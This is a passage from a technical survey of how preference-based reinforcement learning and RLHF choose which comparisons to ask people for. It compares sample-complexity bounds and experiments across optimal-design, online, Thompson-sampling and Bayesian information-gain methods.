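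The objection doesn't change how many labels are needed, and an approximate search would be enough. If the agent always finds a pair at least half as far apart as the best one, the same proof works with four times as many comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) cites a result by Hazan and Karnin that suggests how to search. Their method finds a G-optimal design to within a factor of order √d by solving about d² log d linear maximisation problems. For policies, each one is ordinary planning with a made-up reward.

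*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective instead. Its method, ED-PBRL, assumes known transitions and chooses K policies to run side by side. At every step, the person picks the best of the K states reached. The information from these choices depends only on how often each policy visits each state at each step, so the agent never has to consider whole trajectories. The resulting objective is concave, and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds its global maximum. Each iteration solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward of a state is the information that more visits to it would add.

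The formula leaves out a term for the randomness within each policy. With that term included, the expression isn't concave in general. The true information is at least 1 − 1/K of what the formula gives, which is half for pairs and three quarters for K = 4. The bigger restriction is that the person must answer at every step. If features add up over steps, comparing partial trajectories instead gives at least a quarter of the information the formula gives.

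Schacht and colleagues tested the method on writing six-part prompts for an image generator. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, simulated the user and chose among four images at each step, following one of ten styles. After 10 to 50 training episodes of six choices each, the learned weights predicted about 60% of held-out choices, where guessing would get 25%. With randomly chosen questions, accuracy fell as the number of episodes decreased. The experiment supports the choice of questions, but no people took part, so it doesn't test whether people find such questions easy to answer.

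### Choosing responses for language models

The search is easy when the options form a finite list. If a language model writes eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, there are 28,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a computer can check them all. Generating text is cheap compared with paying people to label it, so it makes sense to produce many responses and label only a few pairs.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply D-optimal design to this problem. Their method, ODPO, computes what share of the labels each pair should get, collects all the labels at once and fits the weights. If features and weights have length at most 1, the worst loss on any prompt after n comparisons is of order d/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of d²/ε² comparisons, the same growth as for REGIME.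 They also prove that no method can improve on d/√n in the worst case, even if it chooses each pair after seeing earlier labels.

The two bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants, 30 and e⁻⁵/4, imply numbers of comparisons that differ by a factor of about 300 million. Both results also require at least d² comparisons, which is 4.2 million for a model with 2,048 features.

Scheid and colleagues also show why the agent should see the whole pool before choosing. If prompts arrive one at a time and the agent must pick a pair for each immediately, an unlucky order can leave some direction untested until it is needed, and then no method's loss shrinks with more data. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the approach to rankings of several answers with a method called Dope. The paper bounds the errors in the estimated ranking but doesn't prove that the design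 is optimal.

D-optimal design treats all directions as equally important, although some hardly affect what the final model does. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for their effect on a model trained with DPO. They minimise

tr(I(θ*) Σ⁻¹),

where Σ⁻¹ measures how uncertain the labels leave each direction and I(θ*) measures how strongly the model's response probabilities depend on it. Upper and lower bounds on the final loss are both of order tr(I(θ*)Σ⁻¹)/n. The loss here includes the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. It falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n because the best policy changes smoothly with the weights, so a small error in the weights costs only its square.

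The criterion depends on the unknown θ*, so Han and colleagues compute it at the parameters of the original model. They prove that this is nearly optimal if training doesn't move the parameters far. In simulations, the resulting design did almost as well as one that used the true parameters. With 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, the average loss was 4–44% lower than with Dope. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the original model worked badly, because most labels went to the same few likely responses.

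Their tests on real language models are less conclusive. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 175 comparisons, and the chosen pairs gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the original model than arbitrary pairs did. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 answer pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1, as judge, more often picked the answers of the model trained on the chosen pairs. But both tests compared the chosen pairs only with arbitrary ones, not with pairs chosen by another design, and training on half the pool is a weak test of how the method works when labels are scarce.

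Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, have a different objection to D- and G-optimal designs, which is that these designs reduce uncertainty about every reward gap, even when the agent already knows which response is better. If a gap is known to be between 1 and 5, more labels won't change the ranking, but if it is between −0.1 and 0.3, either response could be better. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty about each gap by the gap's size, so that near-ties get more weight.

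Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun want to rank every pair correctly, because a reward model should also distinguish mediocre responses from bad ones. Near-ties matter less for choosing a policy. An agent that wrongly prefers D to A loses only 0.2. If the gap were 0.01, it would lose only 0.01, but settling the order would take about 400 times as many labels. Scheid and colleagues therefore measure the loss in reward rather than the chance of finding the single best response. The reward gaps are also unknown until people start answering, so concentrating on near-ties requires collecting labels in rounds.

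## Choosing comparisons while learning

An agent that refits the reward parameter as answers arrive can stop asking about options it has ruled out. In the four-trajectory example, about ten comparisons of C with D put D's estimated advantage two standard errors above zero, and about 20 comparisons of A with B rule out B in the same way. Separating A from D, which differ by only 0.2, takes about 400. The agent can therefore drop B and C early and use the remaining labels to compare A with D, whereas REGIME would go on comparing C with D.

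Choosing comparisons while learning can't improve on the worst-case growth of d²/ε² that Scheid and colleagues prove, but it helps on easier problems. It also lowers the regret because the agent stops running bad policies sooner.

Most theorems for this setting bound the regret, which also gives a bound on the number of comparisons needed. If an agent requests one label per round and its regret after T rounds is at most c√T, then a policy drawn at random from those it ran has an expected suboptimality of at most c/√T. This bound falls to ε after c²/ε² comparisons. At least half of these policies are then within 2ε of the best, though the regret bound doesn't identify which ones.

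### Running only policies that could still be best

LPbRL, the algorithm in Pacchiano and colleagues' paper on dueling reinforcement learning, repeats four steps. The version for known transitions works as follows.

1. Fit θ̂ to the answers so far by maximum likelihood, within the norm bound.
2. Keep a policy π only if no other policy is clearly better, which means that ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ + ρ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ 0 for every π′.
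3. Among the policies kept, find the two whose embeddings are furthest apart in the V⁻¹ norm.
4. Run each of them once, ask which trajectory is better, and update the data matrix V.

If ρ is large enough to cover the error in θ̂, the best policy passes the test in step 2. Any other policy that passes has an estimated shortfall of at most ρ times its V⁻¹ distance from the best policy. The estimate is wrong by at most the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most 2ρ times that distance. The two policies the agent runs are at least that far apart, because step 3 picks the pair with the largest distance. As with REGIME, the squared distances add up to order d log T over T rounds, so the distances add up to order √(dT), ignoring logarithms. Since ρ is of order κ√d, the regret is of order κd√T.

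Keeping regret low can require more labels. Once only A and D remain, LPbRL has to compare them directly. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 then takes 404 labels, with an average regret of 0.1 per label, or about 40 in total. The earlier plan that mixes A–B and B–C comparisons needs only 183 labels for the same precision, but its total regret is about 150 because it keeps running B and C.

### Theorems for known and unknown transitions

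Theorem 1 of Pacchiano and colleagues covers known transitions. With L as the bound on trajectory features and B as the bound on weights, the regret is at most

(4κβ + 2α) √(2dT log(1 + TL/(κd)))

with high probability, where β is of order √d and α is of order LB√d, up to logarithms. The term α appears because the person compares single trajectories, while step 3 uses averages over policies. Altogether the regret is of order (κ + LB)d√T, so an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of (κ + LB)²d²/ε² comparisons. A remark after the theorem has √κ in place of κ, but the theorem as stated doesn't support this.

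The abstract gives a different bound, SHd√T up to a logarithmic factor. The bound in Theorem 1 does not include the number of states, and it depends on the horizon H only if L grows with H. The S in the abstract is probably an older symbol for the bound on the weights, since a few of the paper's formulas still use it that way.

When the transitions are unknown, the agent estimates them from its runs. It gives each state-action pair an uncertainty bonus that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. These bonuses make the test in step 2 more lenient, and they also count in step 3, so the agent favours policies that visit unfamiliar places. Theorem 2 bounds the regret by order

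κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + S√(AdH³T),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

The abstract again gives a smaller expression than the theorem does: (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH). For the desk with 10,000 configurations, six actions, 20 steps and four features, the theorem's transition terms alone are about 200 times as large as the abstract's whole expression. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of this factor, so the theorem requires about 40,000 times as many rounds.

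No algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√T on every problem. Pacchiano and colleagues take this lower bound from linear bandits, where the learner picks one option per round and sees a noisy numerical reward, and use a known reduction to extend it to comparisons. With known transitions, LPbRL therefore has the best possible growth in d and T, but the lower bound doesn't determine how the regret must depend on κ.

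The main obstacle is computation. Step 2 checks every policy against every other, and step 3 searches for the most distant pair, the same search that makes REGIME intractable.

### Drawing a reward at random

Randomised exploration replaces both steps with ordinary planning. In each round, the agent draws a random reward parameter near the current estimate and finds a good policy for it as if it were the true one. This idea, called Thompson sampling, is much older than preference-based learning. A round of RPO, the version by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, goes as follows.

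1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood within the ball.
2. Draw θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹, where β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid.
3. Use any reinforcement learning solver to find a nearly optimal policy for θ̃.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, ask for a label, and update V.

This method explores when the agent is uncertain, as with the earlier agent whose labels cover only A–B comparisons and leave the sum s of the two weights uncertain. Suppose its draws of s have mean 0 and standard deviation 4. It then runs C 40% of the time (when the draw is below −1), D 11% (when the draw is above 5) and A the other 49%. Two successive rounds produce different policies 59% of the time, and comparing any two of these policies gives some information about s. As the draws settle around the true value of 3, the agent runs A nearly every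 time.

The proof compares each draw with a full search over the confidence ellipsoid for the parameter and policy with the largest advantage over the previous policy. A single draw, paired with its own best policy, gives an advantage at least this large with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), about one in twelve. This probability is high enough that the regret exceeds that of the full search only by a constant factor and the effect of the wider sampling distribution.

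The regret of RPO is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. A variant for pure exploration draws θ̃ around zero rather than around θ̂. It may run very poor policies while learning, but at the end it averages its estimates of θ* over all rounds and plans once for that average, instead of picking an earlier policy at random. The final policy's suboptimality is of order √(κd³/T), so reaching suboptimality ε takes on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons.

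### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

RPO collects a label every round, even when the two trajectories are nearly the same. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) adds a rule for skipping such comparisons. Its algorithm, for linear Markov decision processes, adds random noise to the estimated values of future states as well as to the reward weights. After running two policies, it collects a label only if two randomly drawn reward parameters are likely to give reward gaps between the trajectories that differ by more than a threshold u.

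When the draws are normally distributed, the expected disagreement is proportional to ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, where x is the difference between the two trajectories' features. The rule therefore skips a pair if earlier comparisons already cover the direction of x well.

For trajectory features of length at most 1, Wu and Sun bound the number of labels by order (κ + B²)²d⁴/u². The skipped questions add at most order u√d to the average regret per round, so an accuracy of ε requires u to be about ε/√d, and the bound becomes order (κ + B²)²d⁵/ε². They say that the dependence on d may be loose. The determinant argument used for REGIME confirms this by lowering the bound to order (κ + B²)d²/u², or (κ + B²)d³/ε² for an accuracy of ε.

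The number of runs has a separate bound, of order (κ + B²)d⁶H⁵/ε², so a longer horizon may require many more runs without directly adding to the number of labels.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) converts comparisons into numerical rewards so that existing algorithms can use them. Its interface runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory τ₀. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface returns the difference in reward between τ and τ₀. If all the reward functions that are still plausible nearly agree on this difference, the interface returns it without requesting a comparison. Otherwise, a person compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface finds the difference that would produce the observed share of wins for τ. It returns that difference as the reward and discards the reward functions that don't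 fit it.

The underlying algorithm needs the same number of runs as it would with numerical rewards. For linear rewards and comparisons of whole trajectories, the number of labels is of order κ²d³/ε². The underlying algorithm has to tolerate small errors in its rewards, but Wang and colleagues show that many standard algorithms already do and that others are easy to adapt.

Repeating the same question is a practical weakness. With four features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 170,000 answers about a single pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. A person shown the same pair again will probably repeat their previous answer, so the answers wouldn't be independent. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings that contain several copies of the same item.

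### What the extra factor of d buys

The table compares the numbers of labels for an ε-optimal policy, treating the norm bounds as fixed and leaving out logarithms.

| Method | Labels | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known transitions | κ²d²/ε² | Search over pairs of policies |
| Wang and colleagues | κ²d³/ε² | Reward-based algorithm that tolerates small errors |
| Wu and Sun, as stated | κ²d⁵/ε² | Value iteration with noise, linear transitions only |
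| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | κd³/ε² | Any ordinary solver |

RPO has κ instead of κ² because it uses the sharper confidence set of Lee and colleagues, not because it randomises. An agent that combined this confidence set with a full search would need on the order of κd²/ε² labels, so randomisation multiplies the number of labels by d. A random draw in d dimensions typically lands about √d times as far from the centre as the edge of the confidence ellipsoid. This makes the error √d times as large, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of that error.

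With ten features, the agent may therefore need ten times as many labels. In return, each round requires only ordinary planning. For the desk with 20 steps and known transitions, planning takes one pass through 1.2 million state-action pairs instead of a search over pairs of policies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that later work removes the extra factor for some linear bandits, but under assumptions that don't directly apply to preference-based learning.

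### Labelling in batches

If the agent asks after every round, training also has to wait for the person each time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this with lazy updates. The agent keeps running pairs of policies without asking for labels, and tracks what the determinant of V would be if the person labelled every new pair. When that determinant exceeds (1 + C) times its value at the last update, the agent stops and collects a batch of labels. Several people can label the batch at once, and the agent then refits the reward.

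The determinant can't keep growing by a fixed factor for long, so the number of batches is at most

(d / log(1 + C)) · log(1 + 4TL²/(λd)).

The published formula omits the 4, which comes from the limit of 2L on feature differences. With four features and L = λ = C = 1, at most 40 batches cover 1,000 rounds, so batches average at least 25 pairs each. The regret bound grows only by a constant factor.

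The person doesn't have to label every pair in the batch. The agent repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of V, and may pick the same pair again. It stops once the determinant is at least as large as it would be with one label on every pair. Suppose V starts at the identity and a batch contains A–B, C–D, A–D and B–D. Labelling each pair once would raise the determinant from 1 to 7.04. The agent instead picks A–B, then C–D, then A–B again, which raises it to 8.6 with three labels.

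This greedy D-optimal selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer labels will be needed, since every pair in a batch may be worth labelling.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe theirs is the first online method to allow parallel labelling. But Wang and colleagues' interface already lets the learner ask many questions about a trajectory at once, and Wang and colleagues list the small number of batches among its advantages.

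### The Cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO and its two lazy variants, with and without greedy selection, on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. All the labels came from the simulator's built-in reward rather than from people. The learning algorithm was PPO, a standard method that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. The experiment had 10 independent runs, each with 30 rounds of five comparisons, so RPO received at most 150 labels per run.

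All three methods performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The variant with greedy selection reached the highest reward and used the fewest labels. It also needed the fewest labels in the pure-exploration version, where all three final policies were again competitive, although the policies during training were poor.

Comparing RPO's 150 labels with the 4,915,200 times that PPO read the true reward is misleading. Each reading came from one simulated step, which takes little compute, and RPO needs simulated steps too. RPO ran 30 PPO updates in each of its 30 rounds, while PPO with the true reward ran 50 in total. If every update used the same amount of simulation, RPO needed 18 times as many steps, or about 88 million.

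The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from choosing good pairs, because the paper compares greedy selection only with labelling the whole batch. A natural control would label the same number of pairs from each batch at random. The agent also explored using a hand-set schedule for β, which rose from about 1 to 3.4, instead of the value from the theorem.

### Why √T regret can require a label every round

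Cartpole needed few labels, but Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that some problems need many. They study contextual dueling bandits, in which each round has a single decision. Any algorithm that guarantees regret of order √(AT) over T rounds with A actions must request on the order of T labels on some problem.

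In that problem the best action beats the others by only Δ = √(A/T), which is 0.014 with two actions and 10,000 rounds. Distinguishing actions this close takes on the order of A/Δ² = T answers. Fewer answers would be enough if the gap were much larger, and choosing the wrong action would lose almost no reward if it were much smaller.

The hard problem changes with T, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed problem needs a label every round forever. Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm, AURORA, that requests a label only when the preference functions that still fit the data imply different best actions. The bound on its number of requests scales as 1/Δ² and, for a fixed gap Δ, grows only logarithmically with T. It also contains powers of the number of actions and of the complexity of the preference functions.

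Wu and Sun restate a more general form of the lower bound, in which regret of order T^(1−b) requires on the order of T^(2b) labels on some problem. Regret of T^(1−b) means an average suboptimality of ε = T^(−b), so T^(2b) is the familiar 1/ε² in another form. An agent that aims for √T regret needs more labels as T grows because its target average suboptimality, 1/√T, shrinks.

### Starting from existing comparisons

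Often the agent already has a set of old comparisons and can ask for a limited number of new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the best final policy in this case, regardless of regret during learning. Its method, PSPL, uses the old data to form a probability distribution over reward weights and transitions. In each episode, it draws two complete models from this distribution, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks for a comparison of the resulting trajectories. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable model.

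With S states, A actions and K new comparisons, the suboptimality is of order √(δ₂S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors. The factor δ₂ shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons, and faster if the person who labelled them was more competent. In the model, competence depends on how consistently the person answers and how close their reward weights are to the true ones.

This exponential improvement can't hold for every dataset. The formula for δ₂ depends on the number of old comparisons but not on their coverage. A million A–B labels would make δ₂ practically zero but leave the sum of the two weights unknown, so the agent would need new questions to learn it.

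In simulations of two small control problems, PSPL found better policies than LPbRL and an earlier posterior-sampling method. The test against LPbRL was uneven, because PSPL started with 1,000 previously collected comparisons and LPbRL with none. PSPL also needs a known or estimated value for the person's competence.

### Faster rates for a regularised target

Some recent theorems need only on the order of 1/ε comparisons. They replace the expected reward J(π) with

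J(π) − KL(π, π₀)/η,

where π₀ is a reference policy, such as a language model before preference training, and KL(π, π₀)/η is the penalty for moving away from it, which weakens as η grows. The best policy for this target chooses each response with probability proportional to π₀ times e^(η × reward), so it changes smoothly when the estimated reward changes.

Suppose an agent chooses between A and D, A's reward is 0.2 higher, the reference picks each half the time, and η = 1. The best regularised policy picks A 55% of the time. If the agent's estimate of the reward gap is off by 0.1, its probabilities shift slightly, and the regularised target falls by only about 0.001. In general, the loss is at most about ηe²/8 for a small error e, so it shrinks like 1/n as the number of comparisons n grows. Without the penalty, the agent always picks whichever option it estimates to be better, so an error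 large enough to reverse their order lowers the reward by the full 0.2.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agent doesn't need to explore on purpose. The algorithm draws one response from the policy that is best under the current reward estimate and one from the reference policy, asks for a preference label, and refits the estimate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference, so the agent keeps trying everything the reference tries. Its regret on the regularised target grows like log T instead of √T. With a fixed dataset, the same greedy approach needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons if the data cover the reference policy well.

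Earlier papers reached these rates with optimistic or pessimistic estimates. In a simulation with six actions and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling learned about as fast as optimistic methods, though its total regret was slightly higher.

These results are consistent with the 1/ε² lower bound, because an ε-optimal policy for the regularised target can be far from the best policy for the reward alone. The policy that picks A 55% of the time is exactly optimal for the regularised target, but its expected reward is 0.09 below A's. With two options and an even reference, the penalty can lower expected reward by up to 0.28/η, so keeping this loss within ε for every possible reward gap requires η to be at least 0.28/ε. The estimation loss after n comparisons is about η/(2n) when the gap is small, so reducing it to ε takes η/(2ε) comparisons. Substituting η = 0.28/ε gives 0.14/ε²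 comparisons, which is the usual rate.

The proven bounds become much worse than this as η grows. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons in Wu and colleagues' theorem is 6ηe^(2η+1)/ε multiplied by a coverage coefficient and a logarithm. The factor 6ηe^(2η+1) is about 120 for η = 1 and about 80 billion for η = 10.

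## Bayesian estimation with questions chosen for their information

Robotics researchers choose comparisons with a different method, which predates most of the theorems above. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate, and asks the question whose answer should narrow that distribution the most. In the main studies, people answered between 6 and 150 questions.

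### Removing the most volume

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used this approach in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) to learn how people want a car to drive among other vehicles. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) follows the same method, which repeats three steps.

1. Draw 1,000 weight vectors of length at most 1 from the current distribution. The distribution has no simple formula, so the robot uses a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights.
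2. Search for the pair of trajectories that will remove the most volume from the distribution, whichever answer the person gives.
3. Show the pair, and multiply the density at each θ by the probability that θ gives to the person's answer.

The volume is the total density before the robot rescales it to 1. Let p̄ be the Bradley–Terry probability that the person picks the first trajectory, averaged over the drawn weights. Picking the first trajectory removes a share 1 − p̄ of the volume, and picking the second removes a share p̄. Step 2 maximises the smaller of these shares, so the ideal pair has p̄ = ½. The search varies the starting state and the actions of all the vehicles, so both trajectories are physically possible.

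### When two identical trajectories look like the best question

The average is ½ when half of the candidate weights firmly predict one answer and half the other, so the person's answer is very informative. But it is also ½ when every candidate gives each answer a probability of ½, and then the answer is worthless. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that comparing two identical trajectories always maximizes the volume objective. They also give the example of a robot that knows only that the preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. In their view, volume removal worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at a local maximum.

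The flaw also depends on the choice of likelihood. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability with min(1, e^g), where g is the reward of the chosen trajectory minus that of the other. If step 2 used this formula too, comparing identical trajectories would remove no volume, since both answers would have a likelihood of 1.

Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair with the highest expected information gain instead. Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities that the M drawn weight vectors give to a win for the first trajectory. The gain is

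h(p̄) − (h(p₁) + … + h(p_M))/M, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The first term measures the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures how uncertain the person would be on average. The difference is the expected drop in the entropy of θ, in bits.

Suppose the robot has narrowed the weight vector down to two equally likely candidates, (2, 1) and (1, 2). This example ignores the cap on the vector's length.

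| Pair | First wins under (2, 1) | First wins under (1, 2) | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| A–D | 55% | 31% | 0.43 | 0.043 |
| A–C | 88% | 73% | 0.19 | 0.026 |
| D–C | 86% | 86% | 0.14 | 0 |
| A–A | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

For A–B, the average probability of each answer is ½, so the robot's uncertainty is one bit. The person's uncertainty is h(0.731) = 0.840 bits, which leaves an information gain of 0.160 bits. A–A has the same volume removal score as A–B, but its information gain is zero.

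The best question depends on the robot's current belief. If the candidates were (2, 1) and (3.5, 2.5), which agree about A and B, comparing A with B would give no information, and the best question would be B against C, with a gain of 0.049 bits. Bıyık and colleagues also give a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty from each question's gain and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot would ask about A and B under the earlier candidates and stop under these.

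Once the distribution over θ is narrow, a question's information gain is roughly proportional to σ′(⟨θ, x⟩) times the variance of the pair's reward gap. Choosing questions by information gain is then much like D-optimal selection, except that it gives lower scores to questions where one answer is much more likely than the other.

Like D-optimal design, the criterion also counts information that can't affect the robot's behaviour. With candidates (2, 1) and (2, −0.5), A is the best trajectory either way, yet comparing B with C still scores 0.093 bits. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) propose a more general criterion in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes another drawback. Late in learning, the robot tends to show trajectories that its current estimate rates as equal, whether or not they are good, so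 the user sees no progress even though the estimate is improving.

### Experiments from 2018 and 2019

In Bıyık and Sadigh's five simulated tasks, choosing questions one at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question, so 150 questions about driving would have taken more than three hours of computing. They therefore chose questions in batches of ten, which cut the time to about four or five seconds per question. Their best method takes the 200 most promising of 500,000 random pairs, then repeatedly finds the two pairs with the most similar feature differences and drops the less informative one until ten are left. In a simulation with noisy answers, choosing in batches required more questions than choosing one at a time, but fewer than choosing at random. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) later added a method that uses determinantal point processes, which are distributions that favour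 varied sets.

Ten people then taught their own preferences to a simulated car and a tossing robot with 150 questions. Bıyık and Sadigh judged that 70 were enough for safe and sensible steering, and 100 for reasonable convergence on tossing. The learned weights showed real differences between people, such as which basket they wanted the robot to aim for. But nobody knew these people's true weights, so Bıyık and Sadigh couldn't measure the error in the learned ones.

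Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain against volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. They drew 100 true weight vectors of length 1 and tracked alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights. Alignment rose faster with information gain in all four tasks. The researchers also recruited 15 people for two of the simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

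Alignment, like accuracy on held-out comparisons, predicts suboptimality poorly. In the four-trajectory example, an estimate with an alignment of 0.99 can still rank D above A, while the estimate (1, −1) correctly ranks A first even though its alignment is only 0.32.

### What studies with people have added since 2025

Recent studies keep the information-gain formula but change other parts of the method. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes how the robot finds pairs of trajectories to compare. It draws several weight vectors from the current distribution, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the most informative pair. It also searches for an environment in which the trajectories differ more, for example by moving the objects on a table or changing the surface of a road.

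Twenty-five participants answered six questions per task with each of three methods. For a robot carrying a cup over a table, the rewards learned with CRED had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true rewards. Random trajectories in random environments gave 0.75, and a method that explores around its current best policy gave 0.51. For a delivery robot, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random trajectories in the table task.

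Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) did. People who demonstrate a task often neglect some features, so the resulting distribution can be concentrated on the wrong weights for those features. Merker and colleagues make the distribution flat for the neglected features, which directs the questions toward them. In simulation, after five questions, the trajectories that the robot rated highest had a true reward 13% higher than with the standard method.

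They then had 12 people answer ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected distribution improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature was uncertain in the robot's estimate. The two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot identifies them incorrectly.

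A drawback of the explanations is that if people judge only the smoothness of A and B, their answers show that smoothness is good but not how much progress they would give up for it. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

In both studies, the researchers told participants what to prefer. This gives a true reward to compare the learned one with, but people following an instruction probably answer more consistently than people working out their own preferences.

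*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study with 101 online participants, reports both alignment and regret, the average reward lost by acting on weights drawn from the robot's distribution. If the robot gave equal probability to (2, 1) and (3.5, 2.5), regret would be 0.1, because the second candidate leads the robot to pick D and lose 0.2. Regret is much closer than alignment to the suboptimality that the theorems bound.

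Learning more than a few weights takes more answers. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), participants answered 100 questions about each of two features to teach the robot how that feature's importance depends on context. *PAWS* (2026), which trains neural networks, used 500 comparisons per task from ten people.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

A robot can also use its distribution to choose policies directly. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent that doesn't know the transitions. Each round compares the best policies for two randomly drawn models of the transitions and rewards, as in the later PSPL.

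A trajectory's features are the sum of one-hot vectors, one for each step. For the theory, Novoseller and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with a linear one, in which the first trajectory wins with probability ½ plus the difference in reward. This works only if the rewards of two trajectories never differ by more than ½. With this model, the estimate is an ordinary linear regression, and the agent draws rewards around that estimate, as RPO does.

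Their theorem says that, with high probability, the expected regret approaches a rate of

S√(2AT log A),

where T counts individual steps, not comparisons. The proof uses the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret of a policy in one round divided by the information that the round gives about the best policy. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, a large regret must come with a lot of information. The total information can't exceed the initial entropy U of the best policy, so the regret over N rounds is at most √(ΓUN). Here Γ approaches SA/2, and U is at most SH log A.

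The result is asymptotic because Γ is known to settle at SA/2 only once the agent has learned the transitions and the competing policy has stopped changing. The theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes. If the agent knew the transitions, the bound would hold at every finite time for a policy competing with a fixed opponent, but in the algorithm both policies keep changing. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, name an exponential dependence on the horizon as the method's main limitation.

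Novoseller and colleagues tested the method only with simulated preferences, on problems with 6 to 100 states. It clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and performed nearly as well as an agent that saw the numerical rewards.

### What the guarantees cover

Volume removal and information gain have guarantees for a finite number of questions, but not about the policy. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot choosing the most informative question each time gathers at least 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions as that sequence contains. About 30 questions are therefore enough to gather 95% of the information in the best ten. The bound doesn't establish how much information the best ten contain, or how good a policy that information would lead to. The proof also relies on a result about choosing a fixed set of questions, although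 the robot picks each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee has the same form, but is stated in terms of volume removed instead of information gained. A question that compares two identical trajectories can maximise volume removal, so a robot could satisfy a guarantee of this kind and learn nothing. For batches of ten, the guarantee requires ten times as many questions, because the proof counts only one question per batch as useful.

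Finite-sample guarantees on suboptimality come from the methods in the earlier sections, such as REGIME, LPbRL and RPO. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) connects information gain to performance guarantees by bounding regret in terms of the most information that the agent's runs could provide about rewards and transitions. Its theorem assumes Gaussian-process models, but its experiments use neural networks and simulated labels.

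### Six questions or sixty thousand

With four features, L = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, RPO's bound of κd³/ε² is about 61,000 comparisons, even without constants and logarithmic factors, whereas Tung and colleagues asked six questions. The REGIME bound was about 10¹¹ for ten features.

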